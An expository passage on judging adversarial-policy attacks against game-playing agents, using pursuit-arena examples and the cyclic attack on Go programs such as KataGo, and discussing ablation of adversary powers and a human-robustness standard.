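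An attack is weaker evidence of a practical problem when it relies on powers that no real opponent could have, such as seeing through walls or overriding three agents at once. A tester can check how much the attack depends on these powers by removing them one at a time. Suppose a pursuer that sees the whole arena cuts the team's score from 100 to 20. The tester can then train a pursuer that sees only what a real one could see. If the score is still only 30, the team has a practical problem. A score of 95 would suggest that the extra sight caused most of the drop, although the second pursuer may not have found the weakness yet, since it had a harder learning problem.

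Lauffer and colleagues check whether any sensible partner would behave as the adversary does, which is the better check when the adversary takes a teammate's place.

### Are these just freak cases?

Some attacks do depend on an oddity in the scoring rules. Timbers and colleagues' adversary learned a highly effective attack on their Go program by exploiting the scoring at the end of the game. Human players remove stones that can't escape capture before they count the score, and under that custom the program would have won. Most computer versions of Go leave those stones on the board. The program misjudged the result under the rules it was playing by, so the fault was real, but it would not matter in a game between people.

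The cyclic attack is harder to dismiss because it worked on several Go programs from different developers and on two types of network, and separately trained adversaries kept returning to versions of it. It also exploits a mistake that people don't make. Tseng and colleagues propose a standard called human robustness, under which a program should never lose through a blunder that a competent person would have avoided. None of the programs they tested meets this standard, because amateurs can defend against all of their attacks almost every time.

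A tester can check a pursuit attack in similar ways. If the failure disappears when the starting positions move by half a unit, it may be a fluke. If several adversaries cause the same failure, or a person can reproduce it with a joystick, it is probably not a fluke. A failure that also occurs with a slower pursuer or in a different arena deserves even more attention.

The objection is strongest when nobody is trying to cause the failure, because then what matters is how often the triggering situation occurs, which the methods of Uesato and colleagues can estimate. But an opponent who knows about a rare situation can create it deliberately. After the first Go attack became public, online players worked out more cyclic positions themselves, and KataGo's developer had to add those to the training as well.
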